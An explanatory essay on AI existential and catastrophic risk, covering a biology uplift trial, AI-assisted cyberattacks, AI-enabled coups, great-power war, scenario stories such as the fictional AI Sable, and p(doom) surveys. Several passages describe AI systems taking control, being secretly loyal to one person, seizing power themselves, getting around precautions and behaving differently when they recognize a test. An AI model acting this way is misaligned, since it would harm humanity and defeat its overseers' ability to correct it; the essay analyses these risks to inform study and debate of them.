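The best public evidence on ability in biology comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

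Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

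Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each task. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. In the invented example above, multiplying ability by 1.4 would mean one attack every 143 years instead of every 200.

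The trial probably made the work easier than it would be in reality, since the organizers provided a laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. But AI may help a more practiced user more than the results indicate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because AI tools have since improved.

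Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, much like OpenAI's "High" threshold, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

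These conclusions don't contradict the trial, which tested models more than a year older. A developer also has to choose safeguards before release, and waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late.

### What attackers already do with AI

Evidence from real attacks is easier to find in cybersecurity. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively and were cheap to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned this might change. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

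So far, then, AI seems to have made familiar attacks more common rather than made the worst attack worse. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Even a very large attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the carmaker about £196 million directly, far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

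The November finding describes what attackers were doing, but the best models may already be able to do more. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week later, the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. They had no human help, and the testers had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that a model had succeeded for the first time on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended company network. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says this kind of progress changes the risks for all organizations.

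AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the models. How soon ordinary attackers catch up depends largely on which models they can access. The NCSC said the autumn attacks were cheap mainly because the attackers combined attack software with inexpensive open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

It also depends on defense. In September, NCSC official Dave Chismon argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is probably because attackers lose little when an attack fails, whereas a mistake by an automated defense might shut down the business it protects. Software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates over the summer, and at that point nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later,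 the NCSC reported that attacks had risen.

### Why most attacks would be recoverable

An attack that killed thousands or even millions of people would be severe harm by almost any definition, but humanity could probably recover from it. To cause permanent harm, an attack would have to kill everyone despite the three layers of defense that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe, or leave the survivors unable to rebuild. RAND researchers found that causing extinction would be immensely difficult even for an AI system that was trying to, and a small human group would face many of the same obstacles.

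Fewer people would also have the necessary intent. Most violent groups want a nation, faith or cause to survive, so someone prepared to kill thousands may not want to kill everyone. An attacker could still cause more damage than intended, but an accident would be less likely to reach people in remote places.

Repeated attacks might destroy the world even if a single attack couldn't. If AI made catastrophic attacks easy and they stayed easy, disasters could arrive faster than societies recovered. However, AI depends on power stations, chip factories and data centers, so a severe collapse would probably take away much of the attackers' new ability. Repeated attacks would therefore be more likely to keep the world poor and frightened than to destroy it.

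### Seizure of power by a small group

Someone who wants to rule a country needs it to keep existing, so these obstacles don't apply to seizing power. The main difficulty has always been that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that dependence.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove much of this need. Davidson explains the argument in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk. In Ghana, for example, military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation. Rulers with sufficiently capable AI might have replaced the people who refused to cooperate, and the army too if robots could do the work of soldiers.

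Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 20 groups to cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of the groups, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is about 59%. Real groups don't decide independently, because officers and officials watch one another to see who is winning. Davidson thinks this is why a minority can sometimes succeed against the wishes of most of the army, so the need for cooperation is a weaker protection than it would be if groups decided independently.

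AI could also give one side a large advantage in a political struggle if its systems were much better than its opponents'. For example, a president could control the most capable models and deny them to the courts, the legislature and rival parties. Systems might also be secretly loyal to one person. If that person were the head of the company that developed them, Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse would not apply, because it covers only harm that goes against the developer's wishes.

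Mature democracies hardly ever have military coups, which is a strong reason to doubt this argument. Davidson accepts this but is more worried about elected leaders who remove the limits on their power one by one. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. An American president who tried to use the army to remove the limits on presidential power would meet strong resistance today, because its members are loyal to the Constitution. Military robots would have no such loyalty unless someone built it in, and Davidson thinks current law might allow their makers to program them simply to obey the president.

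Wide access to AI would weaken the argument considerably. If several companies sold systems of similar quality, the president's opponents could use them to investigate, organize and plan. A leader who had dismissed the human soldiers would also have nobody to call on if the machines disobeyed. A plot might therefore fail because the AI systems were well designed and refused illegal orders, or because they were badly designed and took power for themselves, which would still be bad for everyone else.

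Nobody knows how well safeguards would work. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but says it isn't clear how easy it would be to solve. People in authority might remove protections that became inconvenient, and badly executed countermeasures could backfire. Davidson's account suggests that AI systems in government would have to actively resist an illegal seizure of power, since systems that did nothing during a crisis would not block one.

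A coup, even in a very powerful country, would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime's rule spread worldwide, became locked in and left humanity with a far worse future. Davidson's argument mainly concerns domestic opposition, so it gives less reason to think a regime would be safe from foreign enemies, unless its lead in AI was so large that no other state could resist it.

### War between major powers

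Foreign governments might not wait to find out whether a rival's lead would become that large. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to fight while it could still win. The rising state could promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise later. Thucydides similarly blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

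Suppose two countries are competing over something worth 100 units, and the weaker one has 40. If it went to war, it would have a 40% chance of winning everything, but it would lose 15 units from the fighting either way. War is worth 25 units on average, so the country prefers peace. Now suppose there is a probability p that its rival's AI will soon leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth 40 × (1 − p), so war becomes the better choice once p exceeds 37.5%. If the war might go nuclear and the loss from fighting were 35 units, war would be worth only 5, and p would have to exceed 87.5%.

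Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to expect peace, as it was during the Cold War. It would weaken if a government feared that a rival's AI would soon make that government's deterrent useless. The government would also have to believe that the rival's lead in AI was real and lasting. This is hard to judge from outside and may often be false, since new AI techniques tend to spread.

Anthropic's policy addresses the possibility of a sudden shift. One threshold concerns AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself, where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The company would consider the threshold met if, for example, automated research doubled the pace of AI progress. A country that started one year ahead and doubled its pace would, after three years, be four years ahead of a rival whose pace stayed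 the same.

Direct evidence for the argument is thin. Constantin reports that the NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by 2028. More operations would mean more chances for one to go further than its planners intended. But an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the European Union blamed on Russia's security service, didn't lead to war, even though it could have cut off power to 500,000 people. States seem able to tolerate a lot of hostility in cyberspace without open fighting. These cases also concern the use of AI as a weapon, so they are weak evidence about whether a government would start a war to stop a rival from developing it.

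Rivalry could be dangerous even without a war. Anthropic says it cannot commit to some safety measures alone, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Governments could reason the same way about each other, and so accept risks of misalignment that none would accept without rivals.

The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, and most of the countries involved recovered within a few decades. A nuclear war could be far worse, but Rodriguez's analysis suggests that some people would probably survive. The damage would be permanent only if the survivors could never rebuild, or if the winner gained worldwide rule that nobody could later overthrow. A war could also push the combatants into relying on AI systems they couldn't control, because a government losing a war has the most reason to hand its weapons to a system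 it hasn't properly tested.

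## Why the outcomes are hard to describe concretely

People who hear that AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone usually ask how it would happen. Published accounts tend to give general conditions, such as RAND's four requirements or the Sienickis' chain of stages, and seldom describe particular events. This vagueness has several causes, which don't all affect the same arguments, though some critics conclude from it that there is nothing to describe.

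### Four reasons for the vagueness

The AI systems in question don't exist yet, so anyone who describes them has to guess what they can do, how many there are and what else has changed in the meantime. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to describing today's world to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or listened to the radio. The task gets easier as systems arrive. Accounts of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, became more specific once attackers began carrying them out.

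Even if the systems existed, people couldn't predict in detail what an agent much more capable than themselves would do. Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play those moves and be just as good. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a character with superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. The problem mainly affects arguments about misaligned AI, and doesn't justify being vague about what terrorists or presidents would do.

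Some details would also be dangerous to publish. A fully convincing account of how someone could use AI to kill millions of people might help a reader do it, so researchers often publish their conclusions and withhold the reasoning. Outsiders then can't tell whether the reasoning exists, or correct its mistakes if it does. Showing the full argument to a few trusted reviewers partly solves this problem. But this reason, too, applies to only some of the arguments. Gradual disempowerment involves no weapons, so its proponents have little reason to withhold details.

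Finally, nobody can observe at the outset that a new dictatorship or a collapse will be permanent. In one future that Yudkowsky and Soares sketch, AI systems spread slowly through the economy while people patch the resulting problems. One day the systems become able to exclude humanity if they try, and nobody notices because the systems have not yet used that ability.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

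In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky used chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He was too weak a player to distinguish the style of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from that of an ordinary grandmaster, so he would have guessed the same next move for either. Yet he expected Kasparov to win a game between them, and the result could have proved him wrong. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that the friend will reach it.

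A forecast of a chess game's result doesn't have to come from forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows why with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. You could write down your probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves, then build a second program that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move would be the same for both programs, but you would expect to do far better against the second. A strange move by Deep Blue probably means its search has found something you missed, while a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

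In chess, this confidence rests on a huge number of games. According to Windows on Theory, no meaningful competition remains between the best human players and software on an ordinary laptop. Chess organizations turn past results into Elo ratings, which give the expected score of a player rated D points above an opponent:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points about 99%. The formula requires no knowledge of openings or tactics, but it needs ratings from earlier games under the same rules.

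One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that we can predict Kasparov's win because his record shows that he beats ordinary masters. No AI system has a comparable record of taking control of the world. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) also point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that the formal theory of chess is a good model of the game but a poor model of war between two medieval kingdoms, since nobody designed it to be accurate about war. In a real conflict, either side might find moves that the other didn't know were possible, and the two sides might not agree on what counts as winning.

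The two sides also needn't start with equal pieces. A moderately good amateur can often beat a standard chess program that starts without its queen. Programs adapted to handicap games are much harder to beat, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes. One such program started without its queen while its opponents started without a knight, which left it with 30 points of material against 36 by the usual count. It still scored more than 86% in its first 300 games against strong titled players, who had about three minutes each per game.

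Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the challenge, then gave players an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games under the new limit, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, outscored the program, 20 points to 14. Kaufman expected the program's results to get noticeably worse with each added minute. Skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, especially against an opponent with little time to think, but not for every disadvantage.

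Nobody knows how large a handicap an AI system would have in a conflict with people. If people discovered it early, it would depend on them for electricity and hardware, which is arguably a worse handicap than playing chess without a queen. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could win if their numbers and resources quickly came to rival humanity's. Winning this way wouldn't take brilliant strategy, but it would require a period of rapid growth, which people might notice and stop.

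Greater intelligence may also help less in the real world than it does in chess. In a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, it stops helping once both players know how to force a draw. At the other extreme, some systems may be too complex for anyone to predict. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes a remark about natural selection from Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". According to the essay, this remark is in tension with their expectation that a superintelligence would easily redesign living things.

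The tension isn't quite a contradiction, because engineers can build things that work without predicting everything evolution might do. But if progress depends on slow experiments or on measurements nobody has made, a cleverer agent may still have to wait for them, whereas both players in chess can see the whole board. The chess comparison is a good answer to anyone who insists on hearing the exact steps an AGI would take, but someone who uses it still has to argue separately that the gap in ability would be large and the handicap small.

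### Stories, threat models and lists of conditions

Some writers try to make the outcomes more concrete by telling a story. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, moves forward a few months at a time and has two endings. In one, AI systems take over, and in the other, a small group of people keeps control. The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows a fictional AI called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story isn't a prediction and that a longer book would have explored several stories.

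Such a story shows how abstract arguments might fit together, and it makes the danger feel real to some readers. Writing one can also expose gaps, because an author who describes events month by month must decide what governments are doing throughout. If the story has dates, as *AI 2027* does, readers can compare it with events as they happen.

Writers choose some of a story's details for convenience. Yudkowsky and Soares set theirs near the present because that was easier to write, and *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they deliberately made events especially slow and comprehensible. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because the real future will probably include strange details that would look absurd in fiction. When AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video, it changed several plot points to make them simpler or closer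 to existing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares base the book's case on the arguments in its first part, so these changes needn't affect it.

Developers use threat models to decide what to test and what to defend against. Threat models are much narrower than stories and easier to act on. A developer can test whether an AI model helps novices in a laboratory or evades a monitor, but it can't test for Sable. Threat models cover only dangers somebody has thought of, and a separate threat model for each danger may miss what happens when two of them combine.

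A list of necessary conditions, such as RAND's, is useful for ruling out an outcome, because blocking any one condition prevents it, however it would otherwise have come about.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same idea to mathematical models and simulations, using a rocket as an example. A critic says that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model could get a lot wrong and still help to settle this dispute, but a model in which the Moon stands still could not. The argument they actually examine is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. A model for testing that argument has to meet several conditions:

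- human concerns such as happiness and harm can't be simple labels built into the model;
- the AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it;
- some outcomes must represent human extinction; and
- the AI must have some way around restrictions, such as copying itself, working through other agents or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

Many existing test environments fail immediately because nothing in them represents extinction. A model could pass every test on the list and still be wrong, just as an AI could meet RAND's four conditions and still not succeed.

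### Why details persuade

Lists of conditions are the least vivid of these forms, and readers may find a story more convincing even when it is less likely to be true. Read the Sequences' *Burdensome Details* describes a 1981 experiment about President Reagan's future policies. In it, 68% of participants ranked "support for unwed mothers and cuts to local governments" as more likely than support for unwed mothers alone. That is impossible, because every case in which both things happen is also a case in which the first happens. In general:

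P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Participants seem to have judged the statements by how well they fitted their picture of Reagan. Cutting support for local governments sounded like him, so adding it made the whole statement seem to fit better.

A reader who finds every step of a story about AI believable may think the whole story is likely, even when it isn't. If a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going as described given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With twenty turning points, the probability falls to about 1%.

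But disaster can be likely even when a particular story about how it happens is unlikely. The version with ten turning points has a probability of 11%, and the other 89% belongs to paths that the author didn't describe. If nine-tenths of that 89% also leads to disaster, the total chance of disaster is about 91%. If only one-tenth does, the total is about 20%. Pointing out an implausible detail in the story therefore does little to show how likely disaster is.

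Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost all paths lead to the same outcome. They acknowledge that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, although even a hundred by the same two people might share a mistaken assumption. They also invite skeptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that such stories tend to make AI unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align. By the same arithmetic, any one of those stories can be improbable even if good outcomes in general are not.

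### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Physicists working on the atomic bomb worried about a much more specific way the world might end. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller raised the concern at a meeting in 1942 that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse the nitrogen nuclei in it. Fusion would release more energy, which might heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

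This reaction could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a 1946 report:

Safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A safety factor above 1 means that the fusion reaction loses more energy than it produces, so it dies out. The calculated factor was always above 1, although the margin narrowed at high temperatures. No measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse were available, so the calculation relied on an estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory later made the measurements and found that fusion was less likely than estimated, which strengthened the conclusion.

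AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that nobody could test by experiment whether a self-spreading nuclear fire could start on Earth, because a bad result would leave no survivors. Physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the answer instead. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood went further, working out what such a fire would require and showing that neither Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain one.

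The history is less reassuring than the physics. Hans Bethe had judged ignition very unlikely before the first nuclear test in July 1945, but the Oak Ridge measurements came years later. Jason Matheny, while director of the research center CSET, said that the calculations showing ignition to be impossible came only after the test, and urged people to assess new technologies beforehand. He gave Bethe's early estimates too little credit, but the full report did appear a year after the test, and it remained secret until 1979. The Oak Ridge physicist Alexander Zucker also recalled that nobody had directly told the experimenters why their measurements mattered.

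Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an account in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped work if the chance of disaster was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly just below that. It isn't clear where such a precise figure came from, since comparing energy gains with losses gives a ratio, not a probability.

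The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Tegmark says feeling good about the risk isn't enough. But companies have no equivalent of the safety factor to calculate. Konopinski and colleagues could make a pessimistic assumption about what they didn't know and still get a reassuring answer. For AI, the predicted outcome changes from safety to disaster as the assumptions become more pessimistic, which is why Carlsmith's estimate varied so widely. A capable AI system might also change its behavior to get around a precaution, which nitrogen can't do.

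### Whether anyone can test the claim

The investor Marc Andreessen regards the case for existential risk from AI as unfounded speculation. According to the reconstruction in *Why They Disagree*, he considers untestable claims closer to religion than to science and thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in the idea of an AI that could destroy the world yet be led astray by a software bug or blind rule-following.

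The alleged contradiction is the weaker objection, because a system can be very good at pursuing a goal its developers never intended. The complaint about testing is harder to answer. No observation could count against the theory if a model's bad behavior is taken as proof that AI is dangerous and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something.

Building a superintelligence would test the claim that it would kill everyone, but Kovarik and colleagues argue that nobody should do so unless they are already confident that the claim is false. Gathering even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI, which would increase any danger. Mathematical theory may not help much either, because a model that met all of their conditions might be too complicated to analyze rigorously. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk of extinction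 from AI is real. If so, the absence of proof is weak evidence for either side.

They also suggest dividing the question into smaller ones, many of which are testable. Researchers can check whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, and whether they take resources that a task doesn't require. The answers can differ between models. In AISI's 2026 cybersecurity test, some models acted against outsiders, but most didn't.

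These tests are most informative when people on both sides say in advance which results would change their minds. They still leave the last steps of the argument untested, because no experiment on a current model can show whether people could regain control from a far more capable one.

Another reply is that the people creating a risk should have to show that it is acceptable, so critics of AI shouldn't have to prove their case. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. The passenger can refuse without explaining exactly how the car would crash.

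The example is persuasive about who may accept a risk on other people's behalf, but the 1% is an assumption, and Andreessen disputes the size of the risk. Nobody could build anything if they first had to rule out every disaster anyone could imagine. The burden should therefore depend partly on how much evidence supports the intermediate steps. Teller's worry deserved an answer before the test because he could point to a specific reaction, even though nobody had observed it spreading through air.

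Competition makes any such burden harder to enforce. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* compared the risks that developers might take in an international race to the decision to conduct the first nuclear test. But asking more of developers than of their critics makes practical sense, because developers have the models, training records and computing power to run most of the intermediate tests long before anyone else can.

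## Estimates of the probability, and how wording changes them

Nobody can yet test the whole claim that AI could destroy humanity's future, but many people put a probability on it. People in the AI industry call this number p(doom). It means little unless the forecaster specifies what counts as doom, by when and under what conditions, and many of the best-known estimates leave out at least one of these.

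### What individuals have said

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, backed the warning. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Common Dreams, he also said that the risk from present models is low, so his estimate is mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

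Hubinger's figure is unusually clear because the outcome is everyone's death and the period ends in 2036. Shendruk quotes it correctly but then describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which would be a much more alarming forecast. The slip is easy to make because Coxon had written about AI killing everyone "by the end of the decade".

Other people's estimates are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two estimates from researchers who have worked at leading companies. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) gives one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes one from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

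| Person | Probability | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (2026) | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None |
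| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | None given | None |

Neither Amodei nor Bengio mentioned extinction in these remarks, though lists of extinction estimates often include both figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prints such a list and warns that the people on it mean different things by doom and often give no date. It puts the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%. Christiano published several estimates in 2023, and the 46% was for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% to a takeover by AI systems and 20% to most people dying within those ten years. Someone compiling a list could therefore quote any of the three as his p(doom), though none is the probability of extinction.

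Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios quotes a more specific statement, which is conditional. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

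An estimate depends on the period it covers as well as the outcome. A constant 10% chance of extinction per decade would give a total risk of about 54% by 2100, while a 10% chance over the whole period would mean a constant risk of about 1.4% per decade. Most people who worry about AI don't expect the risk to stay constant, because they think the danger is greatest when AI first becomes much more capable than people. This makes it harder to convert an estimate for one period into an estimate for another.

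### One survey, four wordings

The largest collection of comparable answers comes from an October 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues answered questions about the future. Of those invited, 15% responded, which is roughly normal for a survey of this size, and the invitation didn't mention risk.

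Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, they asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among good and bad long-run outcomes.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
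|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average. They differ so much because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 15.6%. A headline writer could report the first row as either "the average researcher sees a 16% chance of doom" or "the typical researcher sees a 5% chance."

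The first two rows are inconsistent. Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI than from AI advances in general, although the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap between the means. As in the 1981 experiment about President Reagan's policies, naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference, either because respondents expected any catastrophe to come within a century or because they paid little attention to the date.

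The mean in the last row is much lower, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist. Perhaps having to divide 100% among the outcomes made them think harder about the good ones.

Much larger effects are possible. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger's team in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Some first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other participants'. A millionth of 5%, for example, is 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the 2023 survey's methods, replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number would more naturally have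 entered 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair reply about the AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but it doesn't show which format produces more accurate estimates.

Critics also suspected that worried people were more likely to take part. The evidence suggests this doesn't explain the 5%, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts concedes that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction. Some respondents' written comments also suggest that they had other outcomes in mind.

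### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as coming soon. Other groups have since asked AI researchers different questions and got answers that seem to conflict with the 2023 results.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, and concentration of power got 23.5%.

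These results are compatible with a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, because a researcher could hold that view and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. People also answer an open question with only what comes to mind first, while a direct question makes them consider something they might otherwise have ignored. AI Impacts adds that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, which is a reason for caution about its percentages, but the two surveys would probably have disagreed even with a higher response rate.

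The choice of respondents can affect estimates even more than the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event about AI risk, who answered a question adapted from the first row of the 2023 table. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The organizers had changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried.

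### A tournament that left both sides apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to get more considered answers by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the tournament. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

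The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction, so reporting a probability without specifying the outcome can badly mislead readers. The definition of extinction is also slightly too broad, since Rodriguez's research suggests that a few thousand people could repopulate the planet. But it excludes permanent disempowerment, which counted in the 2023 survey. The AI experts' 3% and the survey respondents' 5% are therefore answers to different questions.

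Participants made their first forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group and later with the other group. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, but they didn't. After months of debate, the AI experts still thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Individual estimates varied even more. Excluding the few that were exactly zero, the middle 90% ran from about one in a million to 37%.

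### How the predictions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

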